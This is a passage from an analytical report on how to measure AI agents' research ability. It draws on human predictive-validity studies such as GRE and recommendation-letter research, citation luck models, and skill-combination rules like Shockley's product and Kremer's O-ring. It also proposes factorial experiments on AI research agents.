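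In six months, developers may not release 50 independent models that can attempt research tasks. Researchers could instead test about 25 models in each of four six-month periods, subtract each period's average from that period's scores, and combine the results. For the old and new models in the invented table, this would give the true correlation of −1. The tests would have to stay the same for two years without leaking into training data or becoming too easy.

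Cost is another obstacle. Giving 14 tests to 100 models takes 1,400 runs, even with only one attempt at one task per test. An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, so 1,400 runs at that price would cost about $395,000, and a single attempt is much too noisy to measure a skill. Short exercises are far cheaper, and repeating them would also show how reliable each test is, which is needed to correct the correlations for noise.

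Before seeing the scores, researchers should write down the factor structures they want to compare, such as one general factor, seven related factors, or a general factor plus seven specific ones. They should then judge each structure by how well it predicts the scores of models left out of the analysis, and repeat the comparison with the component labels shuffled.

Even the best structure would not show whether one ability causes the others. To find out, researchers could take copies of the same model, train some on debugging and others on experimental design, and give all of them the fourteen tests. If training on debugging raises scores on both debugging tests and leaves scores on the design tests unchanged, the two skills can develop separately in that model, even if they correlate strongly across the industry's models.

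## Studies of what predicts research ability in human scientists

Psychologists have collected evidence for decades on whether test scores predict how well people later perform, mostly to help universities and employers decide whom to admit or hire. Factor analyses of AI benchmarks don't provide this kind of evidence, because they only compare tests with other tests.

### Grades and papers

Many American universities have used the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) to choose graduate students. The general test covers verbal and quantitative reasoning, and subject tests cover knowledge of fields such as chemistry. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined results from 1,753 samples totalling 82,659 students. The table gives its average correlations, with corrected estimates in brackets.

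| Outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.23 (0.34) | 0.21 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.41) |
| Faculty ratings | 0.23 (0.42) | 0.25 (0.47) | 0.30 (0.50) |
| Research productivity | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.17 (0.21) |
| Citations | 0.13 (0.17) | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.20 (0.24) |

The tests predict grades about two to three times as well as they predict research productivity, usually measured by number of papers. The uncorrected figures are better for this comparison because Kuncel and colleagues adjusted grades and ratings for measurement noise but could not adjust papers and citations.

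The evidence on research output is also much thinner and older. Most of the productivity data and all of the citation data came from a 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships.

Small correlations can still be useful to a selective programme. Kuncel and colleagues describe a programme that admits one applicant in ten, where a test with a correlation of 0.10 would raise the share of above-average students from 50% to 57%. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.21 would raise it to about 65%.

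### Why selection shrinks correlations

Researchers can only observe how students perform in graduate school if a university admitted them. If it chose people with high scores, those who enrol differ less in their scores than the applicants did, and the scores can explain less of the difference in their success. This effect is called range restriction. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = *Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

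Here *r* is the correlation among the selected people, and *U* is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the selected people's scores. If *r* is 0.20 and *U* is 1.5, the corrected correlation is (1.5 × 0.20)/√(1 + 0.04 × 1.25) ≈ 0.29.

In the GRE data, applicants' scores were 1.2 to 1.4 times as spread out as those of enrolled students. Correcting for this difference raises the correlation between subject test scores and research productivity from 0.17 to 0.21.

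The formula assumes that the university selected people on the test itself, and that the test predicts success equally well at low and high scores. If admissions staff accept low scores from applicants who are excellent in some other way, those students may do as well as students with high scores even when reasoning ability helps with research, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

### Biomedical students and their referees

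Two studies followed students in American biomedical PhD programmes. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, studied 280 people who entered the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. They compared students who published at least three first-author papers with those who published one or two and those who published none. GRE scores, undergraduate grades and months of research experience did not differ significantly between the groups. Scores from half-hour interviews with faculty did not differ significantly either, although only 142 students had enough of these scores to be included.

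The only useful predictor was the rating that accompanied each letter of recommendation, from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average). Ratings averaged 1.60 for students with three or more first-author papers and 1.93 for those who had only helped with other people's papers, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The committee had used the letters to choose the students, so range restriction should have weakened this relationship too.

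However, the students with no papers of any kind averaged 1.82, and the difference between them and the most productive group was not statistically significant. These comparisons also leave out the 151 students with one or two first-author papers, which makes the ratings look more predictive than they were for the whole class. Hall and colleagues suggest that referees did better than interviewers because the referees had watched the applicant do research over time.

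In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) studied 495 students at Vanderbilt University. After controlling for other parts of the application, they found that GRE scores predicted first-semester grades but not first-author papers, conference presentations, or whether a student won a grant. They also had separate ratings for several research skills, but did not test recommendation letters.

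Supervisors rated 210 of these students on ten qualities after the thesis defence, including writing, technical ability, and creativity in designing and interpreting experiments. Students with verbal scores one standard deviation higher were rated, on average, 0.17 standard deviations better for writing, but their ratings for experimental design were almost the same (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations).

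The effects on writing and design could be the same size, because the 95% interval for the effect on design extends to 0.17. These results therefore don't establish that writing and design are separate skills with different predictors. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues also estimated 90 relationships between application measures and supervisors' ratings. Twelve were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce four or five.

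*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022) objects that studies like the one at Vanderbilt provide no evidence about applicants with low scores, because they include only people already strictly selected for reasoning skill. The Vanderbilt students' verbal and quantitative scores were each about 100 points above the national average. The admissions committee also expected applicants with low scores to excel in another part of the application.

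A separate programme at Vanderbilt largely avoids both problems. It recorded GRE scores but did not use them to choose students, whose scores ran from the 1st to the 91st percentile. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) still found no association between GRE scores and how the students did in their PhDs. This makes range restriction a much less convincing explanation for the results in biomedical research, though the GRE might predict more in a field such as theoretical physics.

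### Work samples, interviews and ability tests

Employers can also assess candidates with work samples, in which a candidate does part of the job, and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of research on how well selection methods predict job performance. They estimated a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability.

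Psychologists long considered cognitive ability tests the best predictor of job performance, and an influential earlier estimate put the correlation at 0.51. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, a professional society for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews may be a better predictor.

Work samples are the closest human equivalent of whole-project tests for AI, yet they beat ability tests by only 0.02. However, the estimates cover many kinds of jobs, few of them in research, and the usual measure of performance is a supervisor's rating.

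Much of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31 comes from a disagreement about how to correct for range restriction. In many of the original studies, researchers tested people who already had the job, and the employer had often chosen them without using the test. If an employer hires the top tenth of applicants on a measure that correlates 0.5 with the test, the applicants' test scores will be only about 1.12 times as spread out as the employees'. The correlation between test scores and job performance then needs little correction. Earlier meta-analyses often applied much larger corrections. Sackett and colleagues recommend making none for such studies without credible evidence of how spread out the applicants' scores were.

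*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the reasoning. Making no correction is itself an assumption that the employees varied as much as the applicants. Employees may vary less for reasons other than hiring, since people who do badly tend to leave. The size of the right correction therefore depends on information that many of the original studies don't provide.

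### Personality

One of the two comparisons in Feist's 1998 review, *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity*, was between scientists and other people. It drew on 26 studies, and scientists were about half a standard deviation more conscientious, according to *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists*, which quotes a later article by Feist. This difference may help explain who becomes a scientist, but it doesn't show that more conscientious scientists do better research.

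The other comparison was between more and less creative scientists. *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, from Andy Matuschak's notes, gives its results for two broad traits: the more creative scientists were 0.39 standard deviations higher in extraversion and 0.31 higher in openness to experience. If the two groups are the same size, these differences correspond to correlations of 0.19 and 0.15. The difference in extraversion means that a randomly chosen more creative scientist would be more extraverted than a randomly chosen less creative one about 61% of the time.

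Some of the scientists may also have become more outgoing because they succeeded. Roberts, Feist and colleagues, in *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer* (2024), add dominance, ambition, intelligence and low agreeableness to the traits that distinguish creative scientists, but note that most of the research is on twentieth-century scientists. Traits such as dominance may have helped people get credit in the laboratories of that time without making their experiments any better.

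The results also depend on how researchers measure creativity. *Relationships of personality to differential conceptions of creativity* reviewed 96 studies and found that personality explained up to eight times as much of the variation in some measures as in others. Personality was more closely related to what people produced and how creative they said they were than to tests of ideation or ratings by others. Simonton (2008) wrote that, after more than a century of research, psychologists had still not shown that scientific talent exists as a measurable phenomenon. He defined talent, proposed three ways to estimate the inherited part of scientific performance, and applied them to published results.

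### A personal factor times luck

A scientist's past work might be the best predictor of their future work, but past success also involves luck. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from ability in the publication records of 2,887 physicists and of scientists in other fields. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication.

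A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Most scientists published it within 20 years of their first paper, but changes in how many papers they published each year fully explain this pattern.

If impact were pure luck, all scientists would draw their papers' citations from the same distribution, and the only advantage would come from publishing more. But scientists whose best paper was highly cited also tended to get more citations for their other papers, to a degree that this model couldn't reproduce. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed:

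impact of a paper = *Q* × *p*

*Q* is a personal factor that stays constant throughout a career. The luck factor, *p*, varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. Like Shockley's older model of how many papers people publish, this model multiplies its factors.

The logarithms of the two factors add, so their variances can be compared. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for *Q*, so *Q* accounts for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93) ≈ 18% of the variation between individual papers. Someone whose *Q* is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, while a project that is one standard deviation luckier gets 2.6 times as many.

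Luck averages out over a career. The share of variation that *Q* accounts for in a scientist's average over *n* papers is:

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/*n*)

This is 69% for ten papers and 82% for twenty. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which also applied the model to artists, notes that a high *Q* takes consistently strong work, so a single hit isn't enough.

Sinatra and colleagues interpret *Q* as the ability to make the most of available knowledge. But anything that stays with a scientist and attracts citations would also raise *Q*, including a famous laboratory, good collaborators or a crowded field. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that talent may not be needed to explain the pattern. It starts from an older model in which scientists cite a few random papers and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have citations collect more. In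 simulations, an upgraded version of this model gave results similar to those of Sinatra and colleagues. Citation records alone therefore can't establish how much difference talent makes.

### The problem of the criterion

Psychologists use the term "criterion" for the measure of success that a test is meant to predict. If the criterion measures success poorly, even an excellent test of research ability will seem to predict little.

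The number of papers a student publishes is a poor criterion of research ability. Hall and colleagues point out that one influential paper can represent more work than three small ones, and that a student's output depends on the supervisor's funding and management. The PhD programmes at North Carolina require one or two first-author papers, so the count partly reflects that requirement. Kuncel and colleagues add that many graduate students don't plan a research career, and that the count also reflects people's interest in publishing and their persistence with journal reviewers.

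Citations come closer to measuring quality but are very erratic. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) found that papers from the same journal had anywhere from one to thousands of citations a decade later. Citation counts are also only weakly related to paper counts, with a correlation of 0.30 in the 1966 fellowship data.

Noise in the criterion limits how high a correlation can go. If a test measured *Q* perfectly, its correlation with the logarithm of a single paper's citations would be √0.18 ≈ 0.42. For faculty ratings, Kuncel and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.52, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of √0.52 ≈ 0.72 with one rating. Their corrected figures for faculty ratings are so high partly because they adjust for this noise. Correcting for noise does not help if the criterion measures the wrong thing, such as popularity instead of quality.

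### Whether grant reviewers can pick the best projects

Grant reviewers judge projects rather than people, before any results exist. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. The relationship remained after they controlled for the applicants' publication records, grant histories and institutions, so the reviewers were apparently not just rewarding past success.

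In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the data using only grants with scores in the top 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything outside that range. They found that the scores distinguished poorly between more and less productive projects.

Both results can be true, because reviewers may recognise weak proposals fairly well but be unable to rank the strong ones. Range restriction would also make any predictor look worse within the top fifth. However, the ranking near the top is what matters to an agency that can fund only half of the good proposals. Neither study could include data on what the rejected projects would have produced with the same money.

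### How much of this applies to AI

The GRE, a short test of reasoning and knowledge, predicts coursework performance much better than it predicts research output. An AI test made of short exercises could have the same weakness, so its makers would need to show that it predicts the quality of whole projects, not just scores on other exercises. The result for recommendation letters, though it comes from a single university, is also a reason to have experts read an agent's logs over several projects instead of judging one finished paper.

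These correlations may not apply to AI, because they depend on which skills tend to occur together in people. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that subject tests may predict success partly because people who know a lot about a field are interested in it and willing to keep studying it. A language model can learn the same facts from its training data without acquiring similar persistence. A knowledge test might therefore predict research output less well for models than for people, for whom the correlation was 0.21. It could also predict output better for models, if developers trained the most knowledgeable ones most heavily on research tasks.

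AI also allows experiments that nobody could do with people. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, *p* combines luck in picking a good project, carrying it out and having readers notice it. An evaluator could run the same agent on one project fifty times, then on fifty different projects once each. The variation between the repeated runs would show how much depends on chance in execution, and the extra variation between projects would show how much depends on the choice of project.

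The evaluator could also avoid range restriction by having experts score, say, 200 proposals and then having one agent carry out all of them, including the worst. This would test whether the experts' scores predict results over the whole range, without a correction formula or guessing what rejected projects would have achieved. It would be expensive, and the findings would apply only to projects carried out by that agent.

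A thousand runs of one model can measure its average performance very precisely, but they are not like a study of a thousand scientists. Measuring the correlation between test scores and research output still requires many different models.

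## Models of how component skills combine into research output

Predicting research quality from component scores requires a rule for combining them, even if every component has been measured perfectly. An average lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another, while other rules allow less compensation.

### Four rules

Suppose a researcher has scores *x*₁ to *xₙ* on *n* components, each between 0 and 1, and the components have weights *w*₁ to *wₙ* that add up to 1. Three simple rules are:

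weighted sum = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

product = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *xₙ*

weakest link = the smallest of *x*₁, …, *xₙ*

Economists often use a more general formula, called constant elasticity of substitution:

output = (*w*₁*x*₁^*ρ* + *w*₂*x*₂^*ρ* + … + *wₙxₙ*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*ρ* controls how easily one skill can replace another. At *ρ* = 1, the formula is the weighted sum. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula becomes a geometric mean, which ranks researchers exactly as the product does if the weights are equal. As *ρ* falls towards −∞, the formula becomes the weakest-link model.

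Compare a specialist who scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 with a generalist who scores 0.7 on everything.

| Rule (equal weights) | *ρ* | Specialist | Generalist | Specialist's gain from a 1% better weak skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.25% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50% |
| Weakest link | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00% |

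The products are 0.22 for the specialist and 0.24 for the generalist. The specialist is ahead only when *ρ* is above about 0.21, so an employer who averages the scores would hire the specialist, and one who multiplies them would hire the generalist. The choice of model also affects which skill the specialist should work on. Under the mean, improving a strong skill by 1% raises predicted output by 0.30%, three times as much as the same improvement in the weak skill, whereas under the harmonic mean improving the weak skill helps more.

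The choice of rule also depends on the scale of the scores. A product rule for raw scores is an additive rule for their logarithms. The weakest-link rule needs scores that are comparable across components, because scores of 0.3 for design and 0.7 for debugging may only mean that the design test was harder.

None of these rules describes cases where one skill can catch what another misses. In the filter project, either a good debugger or a good analyst could have caught the data-loading bug. If the debugger catches 60% of such bugs and the analyst catches half of those that remain, together they catch 80%. Improving the analyst then helps less if the debugger is already good, whereas under a product rule it would help more.

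### Shockley's eight factors

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, used a product rule in 1957 to explain why a few scientists publish so much more than the rest. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a blog post about his work, he collected counts of papers and patents from his own laboratory and many others. The counts were roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

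Shockley reasoned that to publish a paper, a researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and revise it for the journal. If output is proportional to the product of these eight factors, someone who is 50% better at each produces 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as much. The product rule also explains why the logarithm of output tends to follow a bell curve, because it is a sum of eight terms, and sums of independent terms tend to follow one.

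How much inequality in output the model produces depends heavily on how the factors are correlated. Suppose that being 50% better than the typical researcher on a factor is one standard deviation on the log scale. If the eight factors are independent, about one researcher in 430 has at least 26 times the typical output, but only one in 2.5 million is at least 50% better on every factor. If the factors are perfectly correlated, about one researcher in six has at least 26 times the typical output. The number of factors and the correlations between them can't be inferred from paper counts alone.

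The figure of 26 also depends on how many factors Shockley divided the work into. His "ability to work on it" covers most of design, implementation and debugging. If those were three separate factors, the same 50% advantage on every factor would multiply output by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

According to the blog post, all eight factors matter about equally. That is true in one sense, since a 10% improvement in any of them raises output by 10%. But a factor explains differences in output between researchers only if researchers differ in it. If nearly everyone who finishes a paper submits it, the determination to submit explains very little of the difference in output.

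Readers of the post also objected that early success brings money and collaborators, which bring more success, and that this process can produce a similar distribution without large differences in skill. They added that researchers can find collaborators to do what they do badly, so a weak skill needn't make a project fail. Shockley's model is therefore one possible explanation of unequal output, and it doesn't account for the quality of the papers.

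### Kremer's O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applied a product rule to production in general. The name comes from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kremer defined a worker's skill at a task, *q*, as the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone whose work always costs 5% of the value. Leaving out capital and constants, the model is:

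expected value = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*

With seven tasks, workers with a *q* of 0.95 produce 70% of the maximum value, and those with a *q* of 0.80 produce 21%. A 19% advantage in each skill more than triples the output.

In Kremer's model, two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one, and a skilled worker is worth more alongside other skilled workers. Suppose two projects each need an idea and a programmer. One idea and one programmer have a *q* of 0.9, and the other idea and programmer have a *q* of 0.5. Pairing the better idea with the better programmer gives a total of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixing them gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Kremer concludes that firms will bring together workers of similar skill, which fits the fact that secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks. He accepts that each such fact may have other causes, and none of the facts he cites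 concerns research.

In another version of the model, workers carry out the tasks in order and can spot a defective product before doing more work on it. The best workers then belong at the end, where a mistake destroys the most earlier work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted much of the figure, and he added the face and hands. Research often doesn't fit this version, because a bad question may look fine until the results are in, when all the later work has already been wasted.

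### Whether failures are independent

Kremer assumes that different workers make mistakes independently, and people make a similar assumption when they multiply component scores to estimate how often a whole project will succeed. The scores in *ARE-bench* provide a test of this assumption, because an attempt passes a task only if it passes every item on the checklist. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 92.7% of the items, and a task has 15.6 items on average. If items failed independently and at the same rate, the model would have passed about 0.927^15.6 ≈ 31% of the tasks, but it passed 66%.

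The same test works for whole stages of research, such as design or writing. The prediction is the product of the stage scores, each raised to a power equal to the share of tasks that include that stage.

| Model | Tasks passed if items were independent (%) | If stages were independent (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | 56 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 44 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 36 | 40 |
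| Qwen3.8-Max | 9 | 28 | 38 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11 | 29 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 16 | 26 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's item failures evidently cluster in a minority of attempts. If failures were independent, it would have missed one or two items in about 59% of attempts, but it did so in only 21%. It got every item right in about two-thirds of attempts and missed three or more in the remaining 13%. For its average item score to be 92.7%, it must have missed roughly 40% of the items in that last group.

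The failures cluster partly because a single mistake can cause several items to fail. In the altered CylindFormer repair, the agent used the same wrong distance in two loss functions and lost an item for each. Some tasks are also harder than others, which concentrates the failures in those tasks even if each failure has its own cause.

Unequal task lengths also explain part of the gap. Short checklists are easier to pass in full, and they raise the average by more than long ones lower it. If half the tasks had six items and the other half about 25, and failures were independent, the predicted share of tasks passed in full would be 39% instead of 31%. The lengths would have to be extremely unequal to explain the whole gap.

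The predictions from stages are much closer to the observed scores, so most of the clustering seems to occur within stages. The remaining gaps of 2 to 13 points could come from mistakes that carry over between stages, or from some tasks including more stages than others. This is modest evidence that a given model's success at one stage is fairly independent of its success at the others, although some stage scores come from only about 20 tasks.

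These results concern independence and don't test the combination rule. *ARE-bench* scores a task as failed if any item fails, so its scores can't show whether one failure would ruin a real project.

### The limit that slow tasks set

The rules so far concern the quality of the output, but skills also affect how fast people work. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by:

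speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

One researcher Owen interviewed thought AI could automate 60% of their time. If AI made that 60% ten times as fast, the whole project would go 1/(0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2 times as fast. Even if that part took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 2.5. The formula for this speed-up, Amdahl's law, is the harmonic mean of the two speeds (*ρ* = −1 in the general formula), weighted by shares of time. An ordinary average with the same weights would give 6.4, which overstates the gain.

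In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer and a co-author divide empirical research into five necessary stages and argue that AI helps least with one of them, research taste, which therefore limits progress. They are research assistants and draw partly on their own experience, but they don't measure how long each stage takes or how much AI speeds it up. Without those numbers, we can't calculate how much research taste limits progress.

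Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same amounts. When coding becomes faster, a researcher may test ten filters instead of one. The project then takes longer than the formula predicts but may produce a better result.

### More trials in place of better judgment

Someone who can test ten filters has less need to know in advance which one is best. If each idea works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* ideas works is:

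1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose 20% of one researcher's ideas work and 5% of another's do. The first needs 11 trials for a 90% chance of success, and the second needs 45. If the code takes no effort to write and each experiment takes a minute, the difference hardly matters.

The number of trials matters a lot if each experiment takes five GPU-hours, because 45 trials then use 225 GPU-hours and 11 use 55. With 40 GPU-hours each, both researchers can run eight experiments. The one with better judgment has an 83% chance of success and the other has 34%. Making code easier to write therefore doesn't remove the value of judgment when computing power is scarce, and may even increase it, because people will have more ideas to test on the same GPUs.

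The formula also assumes that every idea has an independent chance of working. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height. The robot may find some apples that people missed, but it can't reach the higher ones however long it works. According to Iyer and a co-author, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice didn't yield two weeks' worth.

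Multiplying the formula by *r*, the share of problems that the agent can solve at all, accounts for this limit. If *r* is 0.6, a thousand trials give the same 60% chance of success as a hundred. Iyer and the co-author infer that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. However, the apple-picking model doesn't explain why the high apples are out of reach. An agent might instead think of the right idea but be unable to implement it.

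### Feedback between AI and research

If AI improves AI research, that research produces better AI, which can improve the research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this feedback as a graph in which each arrow represents a causal effect. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that the model is meant to forecast whether AI capabilities will accelerate.

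The net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% better AI raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better, the product is 0.4. A 1% improvement in AI then leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the effect dies out. With a product above 1, each round would add more than the last. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, although they seem to be getting stronger.

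Multiplying the links in a loop doesn't require research skills to multiply too, but the rule for combining skills does affect how strong a single link is. The last column of the specialist's table gives elasticities, so if AI improved only the specialist's weak skill, that link would have a strength of 0.10 under the mean and 1.00 under the weakest-link rule. Two forecasters with identical test scores could therefore disagree about whether a loop sustains itself, just because they combine the skills differently.

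Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" from "broad" capabilities, because AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work.

### Changing one component at a time

Experiments that vary the components can help show which rule for combining them is right. Researchers have varied the idea that people carry out, the model that directs a fixed programmer, and the rule for dividing an agent's budget.

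In their study of trading signals, Li and colleagues tested whether an agent benefited from the skills, tools and rules it had written for itself during earlier work. They took six long runs and copied the agent's state at 25% and 75% of the budget. From each point, one copy continued with the agent's own material and another with the original set, both with the same history and portfolio of signals. They ran each continuation twice, for a total of 48. The agent's own material gave no consistent advantage. This design separates the value of an agent's lessons from the value of its earlier discoveries, which a comparison of final results would have mixed together. But the experiment tested only one model, on trading signals, and the agents couldn't keep revising their rules after the split.

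The effect of swapping one component may depend on the others. Better ideas did not consistently help the GPT-4o agent in MLRC-Bench, but a description of the withheld method raised GPT-5's average score in ResearchGym. This pattern would be expected if idea quality and implementation skill multiply, because better ideas would then help a stronger implementer more. However, the two studies also differed in their tasks and in the help they gave, so they are only weak evidence for this model.

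### A design that would reveal interactions

A factorial experiment varies several components at once and tests every combination. Suppose a strong idea scores 0.8 and a weak one 0.4, and a strong programmer scores 0.9 and a weak one 0.5. The rules for combining these scores predict different results for the four combinations.

| Idea and programmer | Mean | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
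| Strong idea, strong programmer | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Weak idea, strong programmer | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Strong idea, weak programmer | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Weak idea, weak programmer | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The interaction is how much more the strong idea raises the score with a strong programmer than with a weak one. Under the product rule, this is (0.72 − 0.36) − (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.16. Ratios help distinguish the product rule from the weakest-link rule. Under the product rule, the strong idea doubles the score with either programmer. Under the weakest-link rule, it doubles the score with the strong programmer but raises it by only a quarter with the weak one.

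A fuller version could have three roles: a planner who chooses and designs the experiments, a programmer, and an analyst who interprets the results. A strong and a weak model for each role would make eight possible teams. If every team attempted 30 tasks twice, the 480 runs would cost about $135,000 at the average price of a TasteVal run with Opus 5.5.

For two roles, averaging over the third, the standard error of the interaction is:

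4 × (standard deviation of scores within a team) / √(number of runs)

With a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.055, so an interaction of 0.16 would be nearly three standard errors from zero. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an equally large effect of a single component, which may be why researchers usually change one component at a time. If the interaction differs between tasks, adding new tasks helps more than repeating the same ones.

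No model should fill two roles in the same team. A model may be unusually good at following instructions from a copy of itself, which would favour the all-strong and all-weak teams. The scores would then show a positive interaction even if the skills simply added up. The tasks also have to be hard enough that the best team doesn't reach the maximum score, because a ceiling would hide a real interaction.

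TasteVal found no sign that separating the programmer from the planner does much harm, but separating the analyst would need to be tested separately. The analyst should be able to request the raw data or an extra control run, since either could expose a programmer's mistake. If analysts do this often, the interaction between programmer skill and analyst skill will be negative, because a better analyst will help weak programmers the most.
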